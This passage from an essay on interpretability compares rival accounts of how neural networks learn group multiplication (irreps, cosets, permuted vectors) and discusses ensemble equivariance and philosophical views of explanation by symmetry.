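Nanda and others had already found this Fourier method in a network that adds modulo 113. With only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer would score 2 and its neighbours 1.997, so the network adds up the scores for several frequencies to widen the gap.

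Chughtai and colleagues found two irreps in one S5 network: the sign irrep, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for odd ones, and the four-dimensional *standard* irrep, the counterpart of the triangle. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When they kept only this part of the scores, the network's loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct answer, fell by 70%.

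Removing the part of the hidden layer that varies with the standard irrep of xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 for random guessing. Removing the parts that vary with the irreps of x or y alone had no effect. Across seven groups and two architectures, the irreps each network used explained, on average, at least 93% of the variance in its input and output weights.

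Chughtai and colleagues explain how the ReLUs carry out step 2 for one-dimensional irreps, but not for larger ones. The step needs explaining because multiplying matrices requires products of numbers from x and y, while each ReLU receives only a sum.

### Checking membership in cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and came to a different conclusion, based on *cosets*. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In S3, the two permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying them from the left by any element gives permutations that all send 1 to the same place, and multiplying them from the right gives permutations that all send the same object to 1.

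A neuron can use cosets to check one fact about the product, for example whether xy sends 1 to 2. This is true exactly when y sends 1 to the object that x then sends to 2. Let v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(3) = −1, and set

l(x) = v(the object that x sends to 2), r(y) = −v(the place where y sends 1).

The sum l(x) + r(y) is zero exactly when xy sends 1 to 2. In the example, x sends 1 to 2 and y leaves 1 in place, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. If y swapped 1 and 3 instead, the sum would be 1 + 1 = 2, so the neuron would be active and its output weights would lower the scores of all answers that send 1 to 2. For some other inputs the sum is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases. Checking whether xy sends i to j for every pair (i, j) identifies the product, and there are nine such pairs in S3 and 25 in S5.

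The two accounts agree about the sign irrep but disagree about larger irreps. If s(x) is the sign of x, the neurons ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) and ReLU(s(y) − s(x)) work like those of network A. Their sum is 0 when the signs are equal, which makes the product even, and 2 when the signs differ, which makes it odd. The sign is a 1×1 matrix, and it also identifies which coset of the even permutations an element belongs to.

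Stander and colleagues tested whether a neuron's input weights are constant on cosets by adding up the variances within the cosets and dividing by the total variance. They calculated this ratio for every subgroup (S5 has 156) and took the lowest. In one neuron, the ratio fell from 2.96 to below 0.00001 over 30,000 training steps. In the trained networks, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1, and for the vast majority it was below a millionth. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S5 networks.

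Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. They argue that the matrix account doesn't explain why the weights are constant on cosets, and that the scores follow the traces only because the network in effect counts the cosets that z and xy share. In the S3 example, the trace and this count differ only by a constant, because the trace is the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus 1.

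### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues noticed a pattern that connects the two accounts. In many of their networks, the matrices of an irrep permute a finite set of learned vectors. For S3, these are the corners b₁, b₂ and b₃ of the triangle, and ρ(x) moves bₖ to the corner whose number is x(k), the place where x sends k. For the standard irrep of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, and together these neurons compute

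f(z | x, y) = −Σᵢⱼ (bᵢ·ρ(z)bⱼ)·ReLU(a·ρ(x)⁻¹bᵢ − a·ρ(y)bⱼ),

where a is a vector that all the neurons share. This is the coset neuron from before, with v(k) = a·bₖ. For i = 2 and j = 1, it checks whether xy sends 1 to 2.

The formula makes the scores bi-equivariant:

1. As bᵢ runs through the set, so does p = ρ(x)⁻¹bᵢ, because ρ(x) only permutes the vectors. The same is true of q = ρ(y)bⱼ.
2. In terms of p and q, the output weight bᵢ·ρ(z)bⱼ becomes ρ(x)p·ρ(z)ρ(y)⁻¹q, which equals p·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q.
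3. The score is therefore −Σ (p·ρ(w)q)·ReLU(a·p − a·q), summed over all pairs p and q. It depends on x, y and z only through w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

Replacing x by gx also permutes the hidden neurons, because the neuron for the pair (ρ(g)bᵢ, bⱼ) takes the value that the neuron for (bᵢ, bⱼ) had before. A permutation is the kind of hidden action that ReLU allows. This may be why the vectors form a finite set. If ρ(g) sent them outside this set, the neurons could not simply exchange values.

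With the values of v from before, the formula gives the following scores for S3.

| w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Score from the trace | Score from the permuted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| identity (z is correct) | 2 | 2 |
| swap of 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| swap of 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| swap of 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| either cycle | −1 | −1 |

Both methods give the correct answer the highest score, but only the permuted vectors distinguish between swaps. Each score is the trace of ρ(w)Z for some fixed matrix Z. In the matrix account, Z is a multiple of the identity matrix, whereas in Wu and colleagues' account it depends on a and the vectors.

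### What this explains about the earlier findings

The scores in the last column average 0 over the three swaps and −1 over the cycles, which are exactly the traces. The scores of a network that works with permuted vectors will therefore correlate with the traces. In this example, the traces explain 80% of the variance.

It would also produce the results that Chughtai and colleagues observed in their tests. Keeping only the traces increases the correct answer's lead from 1.5 to 2, which lowers the loss. This holds in general, because averaging does not change the correct answer's score and cannot raise the highest wrong score. Removing the traces leaves the correct answer with a score of 0, while two of the swaps score 0.5, so the network gets the answer wrong. These tests therefore support the claim that the network uses irreps, but not the claim that it multiplies their matrices and takes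 a trace.

The permuted vectors also explain the patterns in single neurons. The right-hand weight r(y) = −a·ρ(y)bⱼ is a weighted sum of the entries of one irrep's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The weight depends only on where ρ(y) sends bⱼ, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues also prove that any function on the group with both properties has this form.

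Neither property is enough on its own. The trace of the standard irrep involves only one irrep but is not constant on cosets. The function that is 1 when y leaves object 1 in place and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets, but it mixes the triangle irrep with the trivial one.

Wu and colleagues also explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. In 50 training runs on S5, Chughtai and colleagues found the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign irrep, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of vectors that the group permutes has 5 members for the standard irrep and 10 for the product, so a complete set of neurons has 5² = 25 members for the standard irrep and 10² = 100 for the product. Ranking the irreps by the size of the vector set, smallest first, matches how often networks learned them.

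But the explanation has a gap for one of the five-dimensional irreps, which needs a set of 12 vectors and therefore 144 neurons. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail had only 128 neurons. If the other runs used the same width, the networks that learned this irrep must have had an incomplete set of neurons or used another method.

### Interventions that several accounts predict

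Stander and colleagues tested their account by making some changes to the trained S5 networks that should disrupt the coset neurons and others that should not. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity alone, so these networks can't be using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense. The table gives averages over 128 networks for each group. The embeddings are the lists of numbers from which the network computes l(x) and r(y).

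| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
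| add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The changes had similar effects on both groups, so they provide little evidence for cosets in particular. Exchanging the embeddings should ruin any network that multiplies in S5, where the order of the factors matters. It does damage even modulo 53, because the network processes each embedding with its own set of weights.

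There is a simpler explanation for the result for the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues considered especially telling because the matrix account does not predict it. ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2, and in Wu and colleagues' formula the s/2 parts cancel when we add up the neurons, because the vectors sum to zero, so only |s| affects the scores. Reversing both signs leaves |s| unchanged, and replacing ReLU(s) with |s| doubles the scores, which makes correct predictions more confident.

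He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same in a network trained to add modulo 23. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU(s) with |s| or s², but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, when they used s or s³. The functions that worked all include a part that depends only on the size of s, not its sign.

The interventions were still worth doing, because they could have refuted the coset account. If reversing both signs had ruined accuracy, for instance, the neurons could not have been detecting whether a sum is zero. A more specific test would apply the permutation of hidden neurons that replacing x by gx should cause, then check whether all 120 scores become those for gx.

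### From an account to a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues propose a different test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Following a method by Gross and others, they turn an account into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. Use the account to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
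2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the lead of the correct answer in the idealised network.
3. Use the differences between the two networks' weights to find an upper limit on how much of this lead the real network can lose.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

If the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and that lead can shrink by at most 7 in the real network, the correct answer must still lead by at least 3. The program has to check every claim about the weights in the account, so a false account can result in a low guarantee but not an incorrect one.

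The guarantee is only interesting if proving it takes less computation than trying every input, which takes about m|G|³ operations for m neurons and a group of size |G|. Because the idealised network is bi-equivariant, the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run. The whole proof then takes about m|G|² operations.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own account gave a guaranteed minimum that averaged 50.4%; it was nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing this minimum took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

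On inspection, 45 of the networks deviated from the account in one of two ways. In some, the vector a was not the same for all neurons, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks without a known deviation. It must have been close to 0% for the rest, because those 55 already contribute 50.4 percentage points to the average over all 100 networks.

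An account can be true even if a proof based on it fails to guarantee that the network is accurate. The weights of all 100 networks were close to constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues say, but their account doesn't specify the values on each coset or the exact output weights. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything the account leaves open, and under those assumptions it could give no guarantee. Wu and colleagues add that their translation of the account into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The result does show that the coset account, as Stander and colleagues stated it, is not enough to explain why the networks are accurate.

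Success is much stronger evidence, because the limit in step 3 comes from the weights, so a high guarantee means that the real weights are close to those the account describes. The guarantee of accuracy adds little by itself, since anyone can measure accuracy by running the network. In the networks without a known deviation, replacing all the weights with the idealised ones even lowered the loss.

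The method has its own weaknesses. The 0.75 seconds do not include the time needed to find the vectors, an unreliable step that the researchers ran several times, keeping the best result. Their attempts to guarantee a low loss instead of a high accuracy gave no useful bounds.

On this evidence, Wu and colleagues' account is right for about half of the S5 networks. The matrix and coset accounts each describe a real regularity in the weights of all the networks, but not how the neurons combine to give the product. Nobody has fully explained the other half. The known deviations occurred in 48% of the S4 networks, about the same share as for S5, and in 78% of the networks trained on the even permutations of five objects.

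### Correct sums with asymmetric scores

Networks that learn modular addition show that perfect accuracy doesn't require bi-equivariant scores. In He and colleagues' network, the input weights of each neuron follow a wave cos(2πkx/p + φ), with a single frequency k and its own phase φ. The output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with the phase 2φ. If we add up many ReLU neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases, the score is proportional to

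|cos(πk(x − y)/p)|·cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p).

The second factor is the score from the matrix account. The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs, so the scores are not bi-equivariant. For some pairs of inputs, the first factor is close to zero and the frequency contributes almost nothing, which is another reason a network needs several frequencies.

He and colleagues derive the total score for a network that uses the square in place of ReLU and represents every frequency equally. Apart from a constant and an overall factor, the score has a peak of 2 at z = x + y and peaks of 1 at z = 2x and z = 2y, which add when they coincide. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 2, while 6 and 10 each score 1. For 4 + 4, all the peaks coincide and 8 scores 4. The network always predicts the right sum, but the score of 8 depends on which numbers add up to it. The scores are equivariant in a weaker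 sense, because adding the same number to both inputs shifts all the peaks together.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces *approximate* cosets, a looser notion that may cover these networks as well. A wave with 11 cycles over 53 numbers peaks about every 4.8 numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds to roughly every fifth number, even though 53 is not divisible by 5. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. The Chinese remainder theorem is the exact version of this idea. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

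Wu and colleagues' experiment modulo 53 therefore rules out exact cosets but not approximate ones. The same waves fit both the Fourier account and the approximate coset account, so finding them in the weights does not favour either.

The irreps can also belong to groups within a task that is not itself a group. Multiplication modulo 6 is not a group, because no multiple of 2 leaves remainder 1, so 2 has no inverse. But the numbers 2 and 4 form a group in which 4 is the identity: 4·2 = 8, which leaves remainder 2, and 2·2 = 4. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studied a transformer trained on such multiplication and found that Fourier waves on the groups within it explain a substantial fraction of the transformer's internal representations and scores.

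### What training selects

Recent theory explains part of what the three teams found. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar network that uses the square as its activation function instead of ReLU and trains on every pair of inputs. For an approximation of the loss that is accurate early in training, they prove that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irrep, or an irrep and its complex conjugate. The matrix of coefficients that describes each neuron's weights also becomes rank one, so the weights take the form a·ρ(x)b for two vectors a and b. Wu and colleagues had observed both patterns in their ReLU networks.

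The theorem does not show that the vectors of different neurons form a finite set that the group permutes. For commutative groups, as in modular addition, He and colleagues prove that the phases spread evenly around the whole circle. So the finite sets may come from the ReLU or from some other feature of training.

It is also unclear how training selects the irreps. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the choice varies with the random initialization, and researchers still discover it only after training. He et al. can predict the choice in a simplified case. If the group is commutative and the phases start aligned, each neuron keeps the irrep that was strongest in its initial weights.

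In He and colleagues' experiments on S4, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps, because those irreps make up more of the random initial weights. By contrast, the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues never learned the six-dimensional irrep. The S4 network was much wider and was trained on all the pairs, so there was less pressure on it to use few neurons. Wu and colleagues' explanation, based on the number of neurons an irrep requires, may therefore apply only to narrow networks.

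With more than two factors, a network can also group the multiplications in different ways. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that networks with one hidden layer learn to multiply a whole sequence one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group elements. The number of neurons these networks need grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks can avoid this growth because (xy)z = x(yz). A recurrent network can multiply the elements one after another, and a network with many layers can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel. For four factors, the recurrent network computes x₁x₂x₃ as an intermediate product, while the parallel one computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. An interchange intervention on these products could show which method a trained network uses, even if its answers are always correct.

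## At which level of description does a symmetry claim belong?

The rival accounts of the group-multiplication networks agree on what the networks compute and on many patterns in their weights. They disagree about the steps in between. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated these matters into three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The *computational* level concerns what the system computes and why.
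- The *algorithmic* level concerns the steps, and the form in which the system holds the values it works on.
- The *implementation* level concerns the parts that carry out the steps. For a neural network, researchers usually mean its neurons and weights, not the chips it runs on.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites Marr's example of bird flight. Someone who studied only feathers would not learn how a wing produces lift.

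### Placing the criteria

Behavioural invariance belongs to Marr's computational level, because it concerns only which outputs go with which inputs. A description at that level also includes why the mapping is appropriate for the task. A digit classifier that cannot tell 6 from 9 may be invariant to half turns, but reading digits does not require that invariance.

The claims that a network is equivariant at each layer and that it checks membership in cosets are both algorithmic. A claim that it has mirrored filters is about implementation. The presence criterion has no fixed level, since it covers both an angle that can be decoded with a probe and rotated copies of a filter. The causal criterion connects levels, because it requires that changing the network's parts affect its steps or outputs as the claim predicts.

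An algorithmic claim can hold even when the network lacks the expected weights. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of network A's first neuron by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. The incoming weights are now (10, −10) and (−1, 1), so a search for mirrored weights fails. But the outputs are unchanged, and the layer still has an exact hidden action, (h1, h2) → (10h2, h1/10).

The boundary between algorithm and implementation also depends on how much detail the description includes. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version with its own rule for updating the weights, and a run of Adam also needs a learning rate. Similarly, networks A and B both take the difference between two numbers and remove its sign. In more detail, A adds the positive part of the difference to the positive part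 of its negative, while B doubles the positive part and subtracts the difference. They use the same algorithm under the first description but different algorithms under the second.

The mathematics in a claim also doesn't determine which level the claim belongs to. *Whither symbols* makes this point about formal systems in general. People may behave as a symbolic system predicts because the system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while the mechanism that solves it is more like a neural network and only approximates the system. The matrix account of group multiplication may be an example. Its traces describe the networks' scores fairly well, but the neurons may compute those scores without multiplying matrices.

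According to *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, is strongest at the implementation level. This seems too narrow for symmetry claims, since the dispute over group multiplication is about algorithms. Part of the difficulty is that, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

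The word "feature" causes a similar confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *vehicle*, the internal state that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. "Symmetric feature" could describe either one. A neuron that responds only to butterflies with matching wings has symmetry as its content. A neuron that responds equally to a dog's head facing left or right responds symmetrically, but its content is a dog's head.

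### Symmetric ensembles of asymmetric networks

A symmetry claim also has to specify which system it describes. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron learns to estimate the distance between two numbers, and half of all training runs produce ReLU(x1−x2) while the other half produce ReLU(x2−x1). For the inputs (5, 2) and (2, 5), the first network outputs 3 and 0, and the second outputs 0 and 3. Neither network is invariant to swapping the inputs, but their average output is. It equals 1.5 for both orders, which is only half the correct distance.

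Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that this kind of cancellation is exact for infinitely wide networks trained on every transformed copy of their data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width. The *ensemble* here is the average output over all possible training runs, which differ in their random initial weights and choices of examples.

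The theorem uses an action on the weights. Once we choose a hidden action ρᵢ for each layer, a group element g turns the weight matrix Aᵢ into ρᵢ₊₁(g)Aᵢρᵢ(g)⁻¹. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The initial weights have the same probability distribution before and after this transformation.
- If the architecture allows some set of weights, it also allows all transformed versions of them.

The activation functions must also respect the hidden actions, the loss must not change when predictions and labels transform together, and the architecture must allow at least one equivariant choice of weights. The group must be compact, which includes all finite groups and the rotations but not shifts of unlimited size. If these conditions hold and training uses uniformly random transformations of the data, the ensemble is exactly equivariant on every input, after any number of training steps. The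 proof has four steps:

1. Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights the opposite way and then transforming the output: f(gx; A) = ρ(g)f(x; g⁻¹A).
2. Since all transformed examples are equally common, the weights A and gA have the same average loss. A training run that starts from transformed weights therefore follows the transformed path. With random batches, this holds for the probabilities of the paths.
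3. The initial weights A and gA are equally likely, so the trained weights and their transformed versions are too.
4. Averaging the equation in step 1 over all runs gives f̄(gx) = ρ(g)f̄(x), where f̄ is the ensemble's output.

The hidden actions in this proof do not make any single network's layers equivariant. In a fully connected network, we can even choose hidden actions that do nothing, so only the first and last layers' weights transform.

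Real ensembles are finite, so the cancellation is inexact. For infinitely wide networks, Gerken and Kessel show that the average of M members lies within δ of the ensemble's output, with probability 1 − ε, if

M > −(2Σ/δ²) ln(√π·ε),

where Σ is the variance of the members' outputs for that input. With Σ = 1, coming within 0.1 with 95% probability takes 485 members by this bound, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

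In one experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied across the four orientations by about 0.8% of a typical energy, compared with 82% for individual members.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* also tests what happens when the conditions fail. The researchers trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits with random quarter turns. Some networks had filters whose shape changes under a quarter turn, which violates the condition on the architecture. The table gives the average number of orientations, out of four, in which the ensemble's prediction matched its prediction for the upright image. The upright image counts as one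 of the four. The photographs were of a kind not used in training.

| Filter shape | Distribution of initial weights | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric | symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| asymmetric | symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| asymmetric | asymmetric | 3.91 | 3.66 |

Violating the conditions made the ensembles less invariant, but they stayed closer to invariance than the theorem can explain. This may be partly because the asymmetric filters were only slightly asymmetric.

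If we attribute a symmetry only to the ensemble, we claim that the averaged outputs respect it, but we claim nothing about any individual member. Someone who deploys a single member therefore gets no guarantee, and testing that member's layers does not test the claim. One can object that the ensemble is just a larger network. For example, if we run the two one-neuron networks side by side and average their outputs, we get network A with its output weights halved, and the swap exchanges the two members.

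This works because each member has an exact partner. In an ensemble of randomly initialised networks, a member almost never has one, so strictly the symmetry belongs to the training procedure, which is equally likely to produce a network or its transformed version. Bökman and Kahl start from the same fact when they compare a network with its mirror image, but need a further conjecture to reach a conclusion about a single network.

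### Explaining by constraint

The ensemble theorem explains why the averaged outputs are symmetric without describing what any member does. Some philosophers think that many good scientific explanations work this way. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any. Her failure has causes, but the explanation is that 23 is not divisible by 3, so no way of handing out the strawberries could have worked.

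A less obvious example is the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Two angles determine its position. Each angle repeats after a full turn, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a ring. The pendulum can stay at rest where its potential energy has a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point. For a smooth energy function on a torus, apart from degenerate cases,

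minima − saddle points + maxima = 0.

There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, and therefore at least two saddle points, which makes at least four resting positions. This is true of every double pendulum, including those with uneven weights or attached springs. Calculating the forces on two very different double pendulums would also give at least four resting positions for each, but Lange argues that this would make their similarity look like a coincidence, when any double pendulum must have this property.

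Lange thinks symmetry principles in physics explain in much the same way, by limiting what the laws of nature could be. French and Saatsi (2018), in *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, agree that symmetries can explain without being causes, but give a different reason. They think a symmetry explains an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the symmetry. For example, a balance with equal forces on its two arms stays level, but would tip if the forces were unequal.

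French and Saatsi allow changes that nobody can make, unlike a change to the forces on a balance. For example, a collapsing white dwarf star stops shrinking because no two electrons can be in the same state, a rule that follows from how their joint quantum state behaves when two electrons change places. Nobody can switch this rule off, but physicists can still work out that the collapse would continue without it. French and Saatsi emphasise that an outcome would change under another symmetry, while Lange emphasises that it would stay the same under other forces.

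### Why does the mirrored image get the same label?

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label. Saying it does so "because the network is invariant to mirroring" explains nothing, since this only restates the observation in general terms. Lange discusses a similar failure. An ellipse is a curve whose points all have the same total distance to two fixed points, so citing this property doesn't explain why planets move in ellipses. Nothing about being a planet's orbit guarantees that the orbit has it.

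The answer improves if the network is group-convolutional and we take its architecture as given. Every choice of filters then produces the same label for both images, as long as borders and subsampling do not break the symmetry. If two such networks learn different filters from different data, their shared invariance is no coincidence, just as with the two pendulums, but a list of each network's filters would not show this.

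On the mechanistic view, an explanation must name parts and what they do. Williams and colleagues describe a mechanism as entities and activities that together produce a phenomenon, and they value such explanations for showing how to change the phenomenon. An ordinary trained network seems to need this kind of explanation, because its architecture does not enforce invariance. A partial one exists for InceptionV1, where detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into a common detector through mirrored weights. We can also predict from this that removing one of the two direction-specific detectors would make the common detector respond less equally to the two directions.

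This explanation also contains a mathematical step. Exchanging two terms leaves their sum unchanged, whatever the terms are. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's examples are mixed in the same way. Their main evidence is that one can reverse the examples. For instance, we can infer that Mary did not have 23 strawberries from the facts that she divided her strawberries evenly among three children and that 23 is not divisible by 3. The inference is valid, but how she divided the strawberries does not explain how many she had. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction of explanation comes from facts about the world, such as what causes what, and not from the mathematics.

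Lange relies on what people understand to be part of the task or arrangement they are asking about. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* objects that this notion is too obscure to rule out the reversed examples.

The same problem arises for networks. Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem lets us infer equivariant layers from an identifiable network's invariant outputs, but the finished network's outputs do not explain its layers. The weights determine the outputs, and we change the function by changing the weights. French and Saatsi make a similar argument about conservation laws. Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities and lets us infer either from the other. But we change what a system conserves by changing its masses or forces, not the other way round.

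Training complicates this order of explanation. If researchers penalise a network for giving different outputs for an image and its mirror image, the penalty helps cause the weights to become symmetric. The invariance demanded during training then explains why the finished network has equivariant layers. Craver and Povich allow a similar exception for plans, since Mary might choose how many cookies to bake because she intends to divide them among her three children.

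For an ensemble, a complete account of every member's neurons would explain each output but not why the asymmetries cancel. The theorem explains the cancellation and provides the kind of information that French and Saatsi want. If the training data contained only upright images, step 2 of the proof would fail and the asymmetries would no longer have to cancel. A defender of mechanisms could reply that training itself is the mechanism, because transformed starting weights lead to transformed networks. That seems right, but training is not a mechanism inside any of the trained networks.

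### Does the right level depend on the purpose?

Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the only real one, and which level matters most depends on what they want to know. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features in the same layer depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues think this may only show that several divisions are useful, though many researchers treat it as a defect.

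On this view, counting curve detectors in four orientations as four features can be just as correct as counting them as one feature with an orientation. The first count is better for predicting the effect of deleting one detector, and the second is better for describing how the layer responds when the image rotates.

Purposes also matter when a symmetry is only approximate. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to an image and its mirror image in one case out of a thousand. Strictly speaking, it implements an asymmetric algorithm that includes the exceptions. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons why an idealised algorithm might still explain more in such cases. The first is that it is simpler. The second is that the larger system may treat the exceptions as errors, which they are only under the idealised description, and tend to correct them, as further training with an invariance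 loss would.

It may be best to judge whether a network implements a symmetry relative to a stated purpose, though this could make the claim too easy to satisfy. For example, if the purpose is to get the same answer for both orders of any two digits, a stored table of 100 answers implements the swap symmetry. A researcher could also see which tests a network passes and then choose a purpose that requires only those.

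The objection is right that choosing a purpose can weaken a claim, but this does not make every claim true. The idle copies of A's neurons in network C are useful to a researcher who wants to read the order of the inputs. The claim that the invariance depends on those copies is still false for a researcher who wants to know which neurons can be deleted without losing it. These researchers can give different answers about the same neurons without contradicting each other.

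A vague purpose excludes few contrived cases, however. If the purpose is only control in principle, even the unrestricted maps of the triviality theorem qualify. Predicting the network's answers for new inputs without running it is a much more demanding purpose.
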